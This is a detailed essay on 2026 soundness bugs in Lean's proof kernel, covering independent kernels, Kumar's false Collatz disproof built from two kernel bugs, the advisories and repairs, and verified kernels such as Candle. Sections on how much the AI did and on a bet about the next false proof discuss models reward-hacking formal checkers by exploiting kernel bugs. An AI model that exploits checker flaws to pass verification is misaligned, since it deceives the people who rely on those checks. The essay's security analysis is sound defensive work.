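The must-reject tests are more useful for security than the rest of the suite, but passing them is limited evidence because they cover known mistakes and the files are public. The author of a new kernel can keep fixing it until every test passes, and an attacker can start with whatever the tests leave out. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, currently get all 247 scored tests right. Nanoda gives no wrong verdicts either, but it fails to process two valid files because it expects the entries in those files to be numbered consecutively.

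### Running times on Mathlib

Checking Mathlib a second time is cheap compared with building it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* uses an export of 5.9 GB with 112.1 million lines. A selection of the results looks like this:

| Kernel | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |
| con-agua | x86-64 assembly | 10.9 minutes | 11.7 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
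| eink0rn | Haskell | 29.5 minutes | 13.4 GB |
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

The site calculates these times by counting the instructions that a kernel executes and assuming six billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable. The calculation doesn't account for work done in parallel. Nanoda runs with four threads on the site, so a user would probably wait much less than 16 minutes. Sonanoda, for instance, needed 16.9 minutes by this measure for an earlier version of Mathlib but finished in 6.3 minutes of real time.

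Adding nanoda to the official kernel therefore increases the total by less than half. Nano-lean would add only 3%, and it has a perfect score on the tests. Those are reasons to make it the default, but people have had far less time to find faults in it than the several years they have had with nanoda. Several of the soundness bugs in Lean's own kernel came from code meant to save time.

False alarms are also a problem. Lean4lean accepts none of the 97 invalid files, but it rejects seven of the valid ones, including a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler that the official kernel and nanoda both accept. A user who required proofs to pass lean4lean would have to find out whether each rejection was due to a false proof or a limitation of the checker, which could take some time for a file that large.

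### De Moura's case for several kernels

In March 2026 de Moura argued for running several kernels because at least one independent kernel had caught each known kernel bug in Lean 4. Lean (2026), a set of slides from June, adds that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". The slides name nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn as independent kernels, although one follows the official code and another is a fork of nanoda.

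The record partly supports him. Most of the bugs found by then were mistakes in one program, such as the wrong remainder for division by zero, and a programmer who writes the same function again is unlikely to repeat the mistake. But "caught" has to include bugs caught in hindsight, because Nanoda did not support Lean 4 until January 2024 and so can't have detected a bug from 2021 at the time.

The claim is only that the right kernel exists, and a user also has to run it. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Comparator can run only nanoda besides Lean's own kernel. If lean4lean catches a bug and nanoda doesn't, a proof that exploits the bug still passes Comparator.

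The known bugs are also a biased sample. One way to find a kernel bug is to notice that two kernels disagree about a file. A bug that every kernel shares causes no disagreement, so it is more likely to stay unknown. Even if every kernel accepted many of the same false proofs, the list of known bugs could still match de Moura's description.

In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, according to an account quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. But of the three faults that Selsam reported in August, only the one in projections got a false proof past nanoda. That is reason enough to run nanoda as well when checking a proof from an untrusted source, but agreement between the two kernels does not prove that both are right.

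## The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026 and the repairs

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel within a week in July 2026. People working with AI models had found both bugs, and exploiting either one required a specially written metaprogram. Comparator stopped exploits of the first bug but not the second, which made the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture possible.

### The unbound variable in #14484

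Patrick Hulin found the first bug, issue #14484, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It concerned opaque definitions. The kernel checks that the body of an opaque definition has the claimed type but never afterwards replaces the name with the body, so later proofs can't depend on what the body contains.

The missing check looks for variables that no function or "for all" introduces. To check a function such as `fun (h : False) => h`, the kernel examines the body separately and treats h as a proof of `False`. This is harmless because the assumption remains part of the result, a function from `False` to `False`. But if someone could keep the body and discard the function, h would become a variable that nothing introduces, and they would have a proof of `False` that depends on an unstated assumption. The kernel must therefore reject any declaration containing such a variable. According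 to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), it already did this for definitions and theorems, and the fix extended the rule to opaque definitions.

The fix came out on 22 July. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), Lean's developers explain that they saw no new danger in the bug because the malicious metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Limperg's trick of inserting a theorem without any check is one of them. People who used Comparator were safe, probably because its kernel receives declarations as text, and the export format has no entry for the free-standing variables that a kernel creates during a check.

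The bug also has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software security faults. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) gives 24 August as the publication date and describes a fault that lets an attacker create an opaque constant of type `False`. It rates the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. By November there was public exploit code but no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. OffSeq gives 4.32.2 as the first repaired version, whereas Lean's developers, who are the better authority because they made the releases, say it was 4.32.1. OffSeq's mistake is helpful to users, though, because 4.32.1 still had the next bug.

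### Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published CollatzLean, a repository containing a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Paulson's post on Machine Logic describes the procedure behind the conjecture, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting whole number eventually reaches 1, and after almost a century nobody has proved it or found an exception.

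Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the underlying bug as issue #14576. De Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to De Moura, the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and merged it after Breitner had reviewed it and suggested improvements. The repaired version, 4.32.2, is dated 28 July, the same day as the report.

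An hour is very fast for a change to a kernel, though the exploit had already been public for three days by then.

### How a phantom parameter escaped the check

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Before the kernel checks such a definition, it rewrites the definition to remove the nesting. A made-up example, which is perfectly valid Lean, shows what gets lost:

```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
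  | mk : α → Labelled α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

The type `Labelled α n` has two parameters, a type α and a number n. Each value stores one element of α, with n as a label. The constructor `mk` has a single field, of type α, so n doesn't appear in any field. Programmers call a parameter like n a phantom parameter. Phantom parameters have legitimate uses, such as labelling a length with its unit to prevent anyone from adding metres to feet.

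`Tree` is nested because its constructor `node` takes a `Labelled Tree 7`. The kernel processes it as follows:

1. The kernel creates a temporary type, which I will call `LabelledTree` here, by copying `Labelled` with `Tree` in place of α and 7 in place of n. The copied constructor takes a `Tree` and returns a `LabelledTree`.
2. It replaces `Labelled Tree 7` with `LabelledTree` in the definition of `Tree`.
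3. It checks the two types together as ordinary inductive types.
4. It generates the recursors and puts `Labelled Tree 7` back wherever they mention the temporary type.

The argument `Tree` remains after this rewriting because the copied constructor has a field of that type, and the kernel checks that field in step 3. No field mentions n, so the argument 7 disappears in step 1 and returns in step 4, after the check. This does no harm here because 7 is a number, but the kernel would have accepted anything in that position, including an expression that breaks the typing rules.

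A user who types a bad argument into a Lean file gets an error, because the elaborator checks it before the kernel receives the definition. But a metaprogram can skip the elaborator and send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug a fault in the implementation, not in Lean's theory, so it does not affect Carneiro's consistency proof.

### From an ill-typed expression to False

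An ill-typed expression is dangerous because the kernel assumes everything in the environment has already passed its checks. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* describes the expression in the published exploit as a projection with the wrong structure name. A projection consists of a structure name, the position of a field, and the value from which to take that field.

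As another made-up example, suppose a structure C has one field, a proof of `False`, and a structure W has one field, a proof of `True`. We can build a W but not a C. Now take the expression "the first field of a C" and supply a W as the value. The expression is a proof of `False` if we go by the name C, but evaluating it returns the proof of `True` stored in W. Security researchers call this type confusion, and a kernel that accepts such an expression can end up with a proof of `False`.

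According to VulnCheck, the published exploit also had to defeat the kernel's caching, which it did by padding two expressions until their hash codes and approximate depths matched. Böving had predicted in January that somebody could cause trouble with a forged hash code. The exploit didn't need to forge one, because two different expressions can share a genuine hash code.

Comparator did not protect against this bug. The malformed argument was an ordinary expression, so lean4export could write it out as text, and the kernel that Comparator ran had the same gap as the one that first accepted the proof. The sandbox did not help either, because the problem was in the proof itself and no longer depended on running the author's code. Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), gave his own exploit, a proof that 0 = 1 which used no axioms. Lean accepted it at its strictest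 trust setting, and so did Lean's tool for replaying proofs.

### Why an older nanoda accepted the same file

Nanoda did not have the phantom-parameter bug, because it checked the argument that the official kernel skipped. But it had a different bug. It didn't verify that the structure named in a projection was the type of the value. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

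Kumar's file combined the two faults. The expression that the official kernel never inspected was one that the older nanoda inspected and wrongly accepted.

| Kernel | Checks the phantom argument | Verifies the name in the projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before 4.32.2 | No | Never reached | Accepts |
| Nanoda before Chen's bug was fixed | Yes | No | Accepts |
| Nanoda after that fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

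The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that the nature of the Lean bug makes such combinations possible. With most kernel bugs, an attacker has to exploit one particular mistake, such as a wrong remainder, and the second kernel may well get the same calculation right. But the official kernel would accept any expression as the phantom argument, so the attacker could choose one that nanoda got wrong. A different typing bug in nanoda might have worked just as well.

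This is a real example of the overlap problem with independent kernels. One false proof passed both kernels, even though they were written separately in different languages and their bugs were unrelated.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. In the excerpts from skybrian, he noted that lean4lean had the phantom-parameter bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. Adding lean4lean as a third check would therefore not have helped.

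His conclusion is right about 28 July, when a user with the latest nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file, but only because Chen's report had come first. In the weeks before, until the nanoda fix came out, the newest versions of both kernels had their bugs. A user who followed all of Lean's advice could then have accepted a false proof, although nobody is known to have exploited this.

Keeping the checkers up to date is also urgent, because a public fix shows everyone where the bug was. An attacker who finds one new bug in the official kernel can combine it with an old one in nanoda if the victim hasn't upgraded. Lean's developers therefore told users who deal with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. In their later notes on version 4.33.0, they said that such bugs affect Comparator users unless they also run an external checker like nanoda, but left out the warning to keep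 that checker up to date, which mattered most in this case.

### How much the AI did

The public evidence suggests that the AI-assisted false proof of a famous conjecture was a deliberate demonstration rather than reward hacking. Lean's developers credit Kumar with discovering the bug and say he showed how to combine it with the one in nanoda. Max, a formal-methods researcher who later made a public bet about such proofs, gave a similar account. He wrote that Kumar found the bug and used it playfully to publicise his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped to write and that has its own correctness proof.

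There is no public evidence that a model asked for an honest proof of the conjecture came up with the exploit by itself or learned it in training. The case is closer to Stérin's search, where the goal was to prove `False`, than to DeepSeek's small prover.

It is less clear how much of the work the model did. De Moura reports Kumar's view on only one part of this, which is why the exploit appeared so soon after the nanoda fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it would have needed to find only one new bug and combine it with a known one, which would be much less impressive than finding both.

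Breitner proposed another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had recently become available. Other discoveries fit this. Hulin had reported his bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol days earlier, Selsam found three more faults in August with OpenAI's internal models, and Trail of Bits found the string-slicing fault with GPT-5.6 while testing a method of code review. But people were also looking harder for bugs by then, and Kumar's file had given them good reason to.

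Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the case, "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. The July cases support this claim about what models can do, but they provide little evidence about how often models try to cheat when nobody has asked them to look for bugs.

### Where the advisories disagree with Lean's notes

The security advisories and Lean's own notes disagree about what caused #14576 and which versions had it:

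| Source | Cause | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's developers | The kernel didn't check arguments to phantom parameters | Before 4.32.2 | 4.32.2, dated 28 July |
| Brossard | The kernel didn't check structure names in projections, and relied on hash codes that can collide | Up to 4.31.0, and nightly builds to 27 July | The nightly build of 29 July; no stable release |
| VulnCheck | Both the projection names and the unchecked arguments | Before 4.32.2, and up to 4.33.0-rc1 | 4.32.2 |

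When Brossard sent the advisory on 2 August, he wrote that no stable release contained the fix. His information was out of date. According to Lean's developers and VulnCheck's later advisory, version 4.32.2, dated 28 July, contained it.

Brossard and Lean's developers disagree about the cause. Lean's explanation accounts for both parts of the exploit, in which the attacker hides a bad projection in a phantom parameter. If the official kernel had ignored structure names in projections, as Brossard claims, the attacker wouldn't have needed to hide the projection. Brossard may have been misled by nanoda, which did lack the projection check. Before 4.33.0, the official kernel had a smaller gap, because it did not compare structure names when it tested whether two projections were equal. Lean's developers fixed this too, but they class the change as hardening, not as the repair of a soundness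 bug. VulnCheck agrees with Lean's developers that the hash collision is a technique for reaching the fault, not its cause.

An attacker needs a metaprogram to create the bad declaration, but the declaration survives export, so a victim who only checks the exported text can still accept the false proof. Both advisories therefore understate the problem when they say that the attacker has to run a metaprogram inside the victim's Lean process, for example by getting the victim to build a project with a malicious dependency.

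Brossard gave the bug a severity score of 7.1, which counts as high, and VulnCheck gave it 6.8, which counts as medium. They used different versions of the scoring system, so the difference means little. These scores are designed for attacks on computers and do not measure how many theorems are in doubt. Probably no theorems in ordinary libraries are, because the elaborator would have caught the mistake in any definition written in the usual way. Brossard was more concerned about formal proofs used to certify security products and avionics, and he advised organisations that rely on Lean for such work to recheck their proofs with a repaired kernel.

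He also criticised how Lean handled security reports. The project had no published security policy and had not enabled GitHub's private vulnerability reporting. The bug had no CVE number when he wrote, and he asked for one.

### The repairs in version 4.33.0

Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. Its notes in the Lean Language Reference list twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness, and state for the soundness bugs whether they affected people who used Comparator:

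- Two bugs did affect Comparator users. One was the phantom-parameter bug. In the other, the kernel failed to recognise some universe levels that could turn out to be the level of `Prop`.
- Three faults did not. These were the unbound variable in opaque definitions, a problem in the module system, and a clash between users' names and the names that the kernel gives its temporary types.
- One change added more checks for unbound variables. The developers call this a possible soundness issue that didn't affect Comparator.
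- The remaining six changes made the kernel stricter or more consistent, with no known way to exploit the old behaviour.

The universe-level bug got much less attention than Kumar's, although it could also get a false proof past Comparator. A level can equal 0, the level of `Prop`, without being written as 0. For example, imax(u, v) is 0 whenever v is 0. A kernel that misses this may treat a proposition as an ordinary type and let a user extract data from its proofs, which probably leads to the same contradiction as Selsam's projection bug.

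Ten of the twelve changes have higher numbers than the fix for Kumar's bug, so the developers must have started them later. They evidently went beyond the reported bug, and at least one of the other bugs they fixed was just as serious for Comparator users.

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August, including Selsam's three. One of the eight was in the module system and another was in the runtime, rather than in the kernel itself.

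### What later releases added

When Lean's developers announced the fix for Kumar's bug, they promised to invest in kernel hardening, more testing, and more independent kernels and checkers. The hardening is the easiest of these promises to verify. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes several new defences as well as the repairs to the faults that Selsam reported.

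One of them blocks more definitions like the one Kumar's exploit used. The July fix made the kernel check that arguments to phantom parameters were well typed, but a well-typed argument could still contain the type being defined in a form that Lean doesn't allow. For example, if a user defines a type with a parameter α, every mention of the new type inside its own definition must use the same α. The kernel could miss a mention with a different parameter if it appeared in a phantom argument or in an expression that disappears when the kernel simplifies it. The kernel now rejects such mentions. The elaborator already did, so the change affects only definitions that a metaprogram sends directly to the kernel.

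As another defence, the kernel now checks the types of the recursors it generates for each inductive type, and checks that each computation rule returns a result of the right type. The second check catches an error that the first could miss. In the successor case, the recursor for natural numbers must pass the user's function both the number m and the value already computed for m. If a faulty rule passed only m, the result would be a function that still needed its second argument, which is well typed but doesn't have the type that the recursor is declared to return.

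The developers describe this as defence in depth, because it rejects only declarations that were already malformed. It is a sensible precaution, since several of the summer's bugs involved inductive types. The repair to Selsam's projection bug shows why a second line of defence is useful. Somebody had copied the faulty test into the code for inductive types, and the developers had to fix the copy separately.

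Lean Kernel Arena now also tests checkers on an invalid file called nested-unused-param, which appears from its name to reproduce the phantom-parameter bug. In the results from late November, 31 of the 36 listed checkers reject the file, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Four decline it or fail to finish, and one, metalean-fast, accepts it.

The promise of more independent checkers is harder to assess. Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, has written lean-inductive-models, which checks inductive types by translating them into simpler ones. It rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the caching fault. Many other kernels have appeared on the arena's site since the spring, but volunteers wrote most of them, so their number is weak evidence of how much the Lean FRO has invested.

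### A bet on the next false proof

Max's bet was about whether a false proof could fool experts for longer than Kumar's did. His opponent, Thomas, writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. They staked $256, which the loser will give to a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if all of this happens within a year of the bet's publication:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
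- People discuss it on a forum such as Lean Zulip, perhaps because it claims an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time on it.
- The proof turns out to be flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.
- Despite the experts' attention, finding the flaw takes at least 48 hours.

Max and Thomas both think that people will find more soundness bugs and that some capable model will cheat, but they disagree about whether experts would be fooled for two days.

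Max expects AI companies to spend heavily on training models on formal proofs, because a computer can check the results. Such training often produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He suggests that this may already have happened, since it isn't clear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or came across some through reward hacking. He also draws on his experience in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips. He expects models to become good enough at writing deliberately obscure code to get past a quick expert review.

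Thomas thinks that exploits are fragile and that Lean gives experts many ways to expose them. He gives Kumar's malformed definition as an example. Lean's editor fails when a user tries to inspect the definition, and the elaborator reports an error if someone prints it as ordinary source code and compiles the result. Experts could automate the second test and apply it to every declaration in a suspicious proof.

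He also argues that a metaprogram needs distinctive commands to interfere with Lean, and that a reviewer can often find them with a text search. If the exploit is in the kernel, the attacker has to get it through the export file, which contains no running code. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and safely examine it in as many ways as they like.

These arguments are good for a short proof that people already distrust, but weaker for a very large one. Thomas worries about a small exploit in a huge project, and huge projects already exist, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Printing and recompiling every declaration in one would probably produce many false alarms, because Lean can't always read back its own output. Thomas also admits that he gave little attention to errors in the trusted statement. None of his methods for exposing a kernel exploit would reveal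 that a definition means something slightly different from what mathematicians intended, so such an error may be Max's best chance of winning.

Kumar's own proof would be a doubtful test of the terms. It passed Comparator, but according to Max, anyone who reviewed it could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The three days that passed before Gopinathan traced the bug are therefore the time it took to find the cause, not the time experts believed the result.

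Under the terms, Max wins only if somebody discovers the flaw, so the worst case, a false proof that fools everyone for the whole year, would count in Thomas's favour. The two made their bet after Kumar's file appeared, so it runs until at least late July 2027. Neither appears to have claimed victory so far.

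## Smaller kernels and kernels proved correct

Checking a proof with several kernels limits the damage from a bug in any one of them. Developers can also try to reduce the number of bugs, either by giving the kernel less to do or by proving its code correct. The HOL systems show how small a kernel can be, and one of them, Candle, has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. People working on Lean have started on both approaches but finished neither.

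### The LCF design

Isabelle and the HOL systems take their design from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Paulson (2018) says in *Computational Logic* that LCF's main attraction is that users can write their own proof-finding programs without risking correctness.

Milner's idea was to make "theorem" a data type in ML, a programming language his group created for the purpose. A user's program can store theorems and pass them around, but only the kernel's functions can create one, and each function implements a rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". If the inputs don't have this form, it reports an error. Programmers call this an abstract type, because code outside the kernel has no access to how its values are built.

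A tactic in such a system can be arbitrarily complicated, but it has to call the kernel's functions to get a theorem. If the tactic has a bug, it fails or returns a theorem that the user didn't want. Limperg's trick of inserting an unchecked theorem into Lean's records would not compile, because no function turns a bare statement into a theorem. But this protection depends on the programming language. HOL Light runs in OCaml, a descendant of ML with an unsafe function that relabels a value as another type, and a dishonest author could use it to forge a theorem.

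HOL Light's kernel has ten inference rules, three axioms and about 500 lines of code. It has no built-in inductive types. If a user wants a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it:

1. The program chooses an existing type that is large enough to encode every tree, such as sets of sequences of numbers.
2. It defines which of these sets count as trees and proves that at least one does.
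3. It asks the kernel for a new type with one element for each such set. The kernel has a rule for this, which requires the proof from step 2.
4. It defines the constructors using the encoding, and proves induction and the rule for recursive functions as ordinary theorems.

A mistake in this program can't produce a false theorem, because every step goes through the kernel's rules. Lean's kernel generates the recursor itself, so a mistake in that code can produce one.

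### Paulson's argument

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture led Paulson to question the design of Lean's kernel in his July post on Machine Logic, where he asked why it has to do so much. The developers of Isabelle and the HOL systems did the hard work of deriving inductive types and recursive functions from simpler principles. Systems that keep proof terms tend to build both into the kernel, and Paulson doubts that they need to.

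The record supports him on inductive types. The phantom-parameter bug was in code that a HOL kernel doesn't have, and Lean experts had expected trouble there. Breitner (2024), who opened the discussion *kernel extension*, said in it that if he had to bet on where somebody would find a soundness bug, the handling of mutual inductive types (types defined together) would be high on his list. Arthur Adjedj agreed and pointed out that the kernel never checked the recursors it generated. Breitner thought that such a check would take little work. Lean's developers added one almost two years later, after Kumar's file.

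Adjedj had been more optimistic earlier in the discussion. He was extending how the kernel translates nested types, and he argued that this would hardly enlarge the trusted base because the kernel makes all the important checks after the translation. The argument was reasonable, but the translation removed the phantom parameter from the definition before those checks. Carneiro had asked for a better justification for changing the kernel than "it seems like it should work".

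Lean already follows Paulson's advice for recursive functions. Lean's *Inductive Types* explains that these functions reach the kernel only as uses of recursors. Rocq's kernel still needs its guard checker.

A smaller kernel would not have prevented every fault from the summer, though. The reference counter that wrapped around was in Lean's runtime, and an LCF system also depends on the runtime of its programming language.

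### Speed and convenience

The main defence of Lean's larger kernel is speed. To multiply two large numbers, HOL Light has to build a chain of theorems about their digits, whereas Lean's kernel calls a C function. The difference matters more because Lean keeps proof terms. HOL Light can discard a theorem's derivation once it has the result, but in Lean any step that the kernel no longer does itself has to appear in the proof term, so there is a longer proof to store and check.

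Encoding a type using simpler ones can also make proofs less convenient to write. Lean's kernel can replace `x + 0` with `x` by computation, without a proof. After the encoding, some equations that used to hold by computation may become theorems that a proof has to cite. HOL users don't lose anything here, because nearly all such equations are already theorems in their systems.

These objections are stronger for arithmetic than for inductive types. Lean 3 translated nested types outside the kernel, and Adjedj suspected that Lean's developers gave this up mainly because it was slow. But Breitner noted that one cause of the slowness, the way Lean 3's simplifier looked up lemmas, no longer exists in Lean 4. Carneiro called the old translation "both buggy and incomplete" but would still love to see nested types moved out of the kernel. Nobody in the discussion measured how slow the translation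 would be today.

### How lean-inductive-models checks a definition

Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a compromise. The official kernel still handles inductive types, and a separate tool tries to justify each definition by translating it into simpler ones.

Take a type `Tree` whose constructor `node` accepts a list of trees. Carneiro showed in the 2024 discussion how to express a similar type without nesting. Adapted to this case, his encoding looks like this:

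```
inductive Kind where
  | tree | list

inductive TreeGen : Kind → Type where
  | node : TreeGen .list → TreeGen .tree
  | nil  : TreeGen .list
  | cons : TreeGen .tree → TreeGen .list → TreeGen .list
```

Elements of `TreeGen .tree` represent trees, and elements of `TreeGen .list` represent lists of trees. The translation also needs functions that convert between `TreeGen .list` and Lean's ordinary lists, since the original `node` takes an ordinary list.

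The translation is a useful check only if the new definitions behave like the old ones. Breitner had listed suitable conditions in 2024, when he was considering a change to the kernel. The replacements for `Tree`, its constructors and its recursor must have the same types as the originals, with the new definitions substituted throughout. The recursor's computation rules must also hold for the replacements.

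A kernel that supports only simple inductive types can check all of this. If the official kernel had generated a recursor that led to `False`, a construction from sound definitions could not match it, and the check would fail. This method, known as translation validation, does not require a proof that the translator is free of bugs, because the kernel checks each translation.

In principle the method could be applied widely, because Carneiro showed in his thesis that a fixed set of inductive types is enough for the version of Lean's theory he studied. The main one is the W-type, a general type of trees in which the label on each node determines how many branches it has. But Carneiro warned that adding computation rules to the kernel later could make evaluation run forever. Breitner's tool avoids this danger as long as it only checks definitions and does not change the kernel's rules.

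The tool still needs work. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* uses an invalid file based on the caching fault that Lean's developers fixed in August. A checker listed as ind-models, apparently the same tool, ended with an error on this file instead of rejecting it. This result is safe because the checker did not accept the false proof, but a user can't tell from an error whether the proof is bad or the tool has reached its limits.

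*Lean4Less* (Vaishnav, 2025) presents a translation from Lean to smaller theories, partly to make Lean's mathematics available in other proof assistants. Where Lean's kernel would treat two types as equal automatically, a translation of this kind inserts an explicit conversion with a proof that they are equal. The kernel for the smaller theory then needs fewer rules, but the terms are longer.

### What a correctness proof states

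A correctness proof for a kernel treats the program as a mathematical object and compares it with a specification, here the typing rules. The main theorem is that the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts e as a proof of α only if ⊢ e : α. The consistency of the rules needs a separate proof, such as the one in Carneiro's thesis.

The proof handles one function at a time. In Carneiro's specification of Lean4Lean, if the equality test returns true, the two terms must be equal according to the rules. Any result returned by the function that simplifies terms must equal the original term. If the function that works out types returns α for e, then ⊢ e : α must hold.

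These functions call each other, so Carneiro had to keep his proof about them from becoming circular. He added a counter that limits how deeply the calls can nest, currently to 1,000, and the checker reports an error when it reaches the limit. The proof for each level can then rely on the proofs for the levels below it. All of Mathlib checks within this limit. Without a limit, Carneiro could not have proved that checking always finishes, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a term that Lean's rules would keep evaluating forever.

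### Lean4Lean and the code it copied

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean so that he could both run it and prove theorems about it. It can check Lean's own code, the Batteries library and all of Mathlib. He reports that it is 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel. The results on Lean Kernel Arena are mostly similar. Lean4Lean takes 20% longer on Mathlib and 65% longer on a large file called con-leche, but 79 times as long on one test designed to slow checkers down.

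The correctness proof has to connect the program's data with the specification. The program uses twelve kinds of expression and the specification uses six, so Carneiro defined a relation between them. For instance, the relation matches each built-in numeral with its definition in terms of successors. Projections were the hardest to translate, because the corresponding recursor depends on the type of the value whose field is projected.

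Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, but the full proof still depends on unproved statements about Lean's rules. One is unique typing, which he had claimed in his thesis. Another is strengthening, the principle that removing unused variables from the context doesn't change which terms are equal. Carneiro mentions that the MetaRocq team found a bug in Rocq while working on this seemingly obvious property.

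Inductive types are the largest gap in the theory. Lean4Lean checks them in practice, but Carneiro has not yet specified exactly which computation rules a valid definition may add. The specification may also change. In *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean*, Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues (2026) argue that neither system supports nested types adequately, and they propose a new condition for which definitions to allow.

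Lean4Lean inherited the phantom-parameter bug, #14576, from the C++ code for inductive types. The bug was in a part of Lean4Lean that Carneiro had not proved correct. A complete proof would probably have exposed it, because he would have had to show that everything the checker adds to the environment is well typed, and he could not have shown this for an argument that the checker never checked.

He copied the C++ code on purpose. In 2024 he called Lean4Lean "a carbon copy" and asked other developers to tell him about every change to the kernel. A proof about one program is strong evidence about the other only while both do the same things in the same order. According to Lean's notes on change #14582, the official kernel now rejects inductive definitions that mention the new type with the wrong parameters. In late November, Lean4Lean still accepted two test files, nested-nonuniform-param and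 vanishing-occurrence, whose names suggest definitions of this kind. The arena classes both as corner cases with no expected answer, so the difference may be harmless, but a proof about Lean4Lean would not cover the new check in the C++ code.

### Candle and MetaRocq

Candle is a version of HOL Light with a much more complete proof. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented it in 2022. They wrote it in CakeML, a variant of ML whose compiler already had a correctness proof. Their result combines several theorems:

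- The inference rules of HOL preserve truth when one interprets the logic in set theory.
- The kernel's functions implement those rules.
- No program that a user enters can create a theorem without going through the kernel, so the trick of relabelling a value in OCaml has no equivalent.
- The compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source code specifies.

The final theorem therefore covers the program the processor runs, so any theorem Candle prints follows from its axioms and definitions. Abrahamsson and his colleagues checked the proof in HOL4, another HOL system. In 2023, Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to the kernel and proved it correct. This is a good answer to the objection about speed, since a kernel can safely do more work if each addition is proved correct. However, Candle can't check Lean's proof terms, so moving Mathlib to Candle would require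 translating the library into a different logic.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, applies the same approach to Rocq. Its developers specified Rocq's core language in Rocq itself and wrote a checker that they proved sound and complete for this specification. The published proof leaves out the module system and some of Rocq's rules for equality and universes. It also assumes the necessary properties of the guard condition.

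These omissions matter because the module system and the guard condition have both caused soundness bugs. The verified checker avoids the bugs in Rocq's fast evaluation machines because it doesn't use them, but the proof does not show that Rocq's ordinary kernel is correct.

### Gödel's theorem and the remaining trusted base

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such projects can achieve: a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that Lean can never derive `False` would therefore need an assumption beyond Lean's own axioms. A proof without one would show that Lean is inconsistent.

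John Harrison worked around this limit in two ways in HOL Light. He added an axiom that made the system strong enough to prove HOL's whole logic consistent. Without that axiom, he proved the consistency of a weaker logic that lacked HOL's axiom of infinity. MetaRocq's developers instead assume that evaluating a well-typed term always finishes, which implies consistency. Lean4Lean's main theorem can avoid the problem because it is only about whether the program follows the rules, and the consistency of those rules is left to a separate argument.

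A more practical worry is circularity, because if Lean checks the proof that Lean4Lean is correct, a soundness bug in Lean could let a mistake through. The risk is small when people write the proof honestly, since they would have to hit the bug by accident. They can also export the proof to nanoda. The risk would be larger if the proof were written by an AI system that had learned to exploit the checker. Abrahamsson and his colleagues reduced the problem for Candle by checking its proof in a different program.

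The specification can also be wrong. Carneiro's rules allow the environment to supply extra equations, and he plans to use this to add the computation rules for inductive types. If his definition of a valid inductive type permitted one false equation, a checker could follow the specification and still accept a proof of `False`. A consistency proof for the same specification would rule this out, which is a good reason to carry out that proof in a proof assistant, along with the checker's correctness proof, instead of relying on the consistency proof in the thesis.

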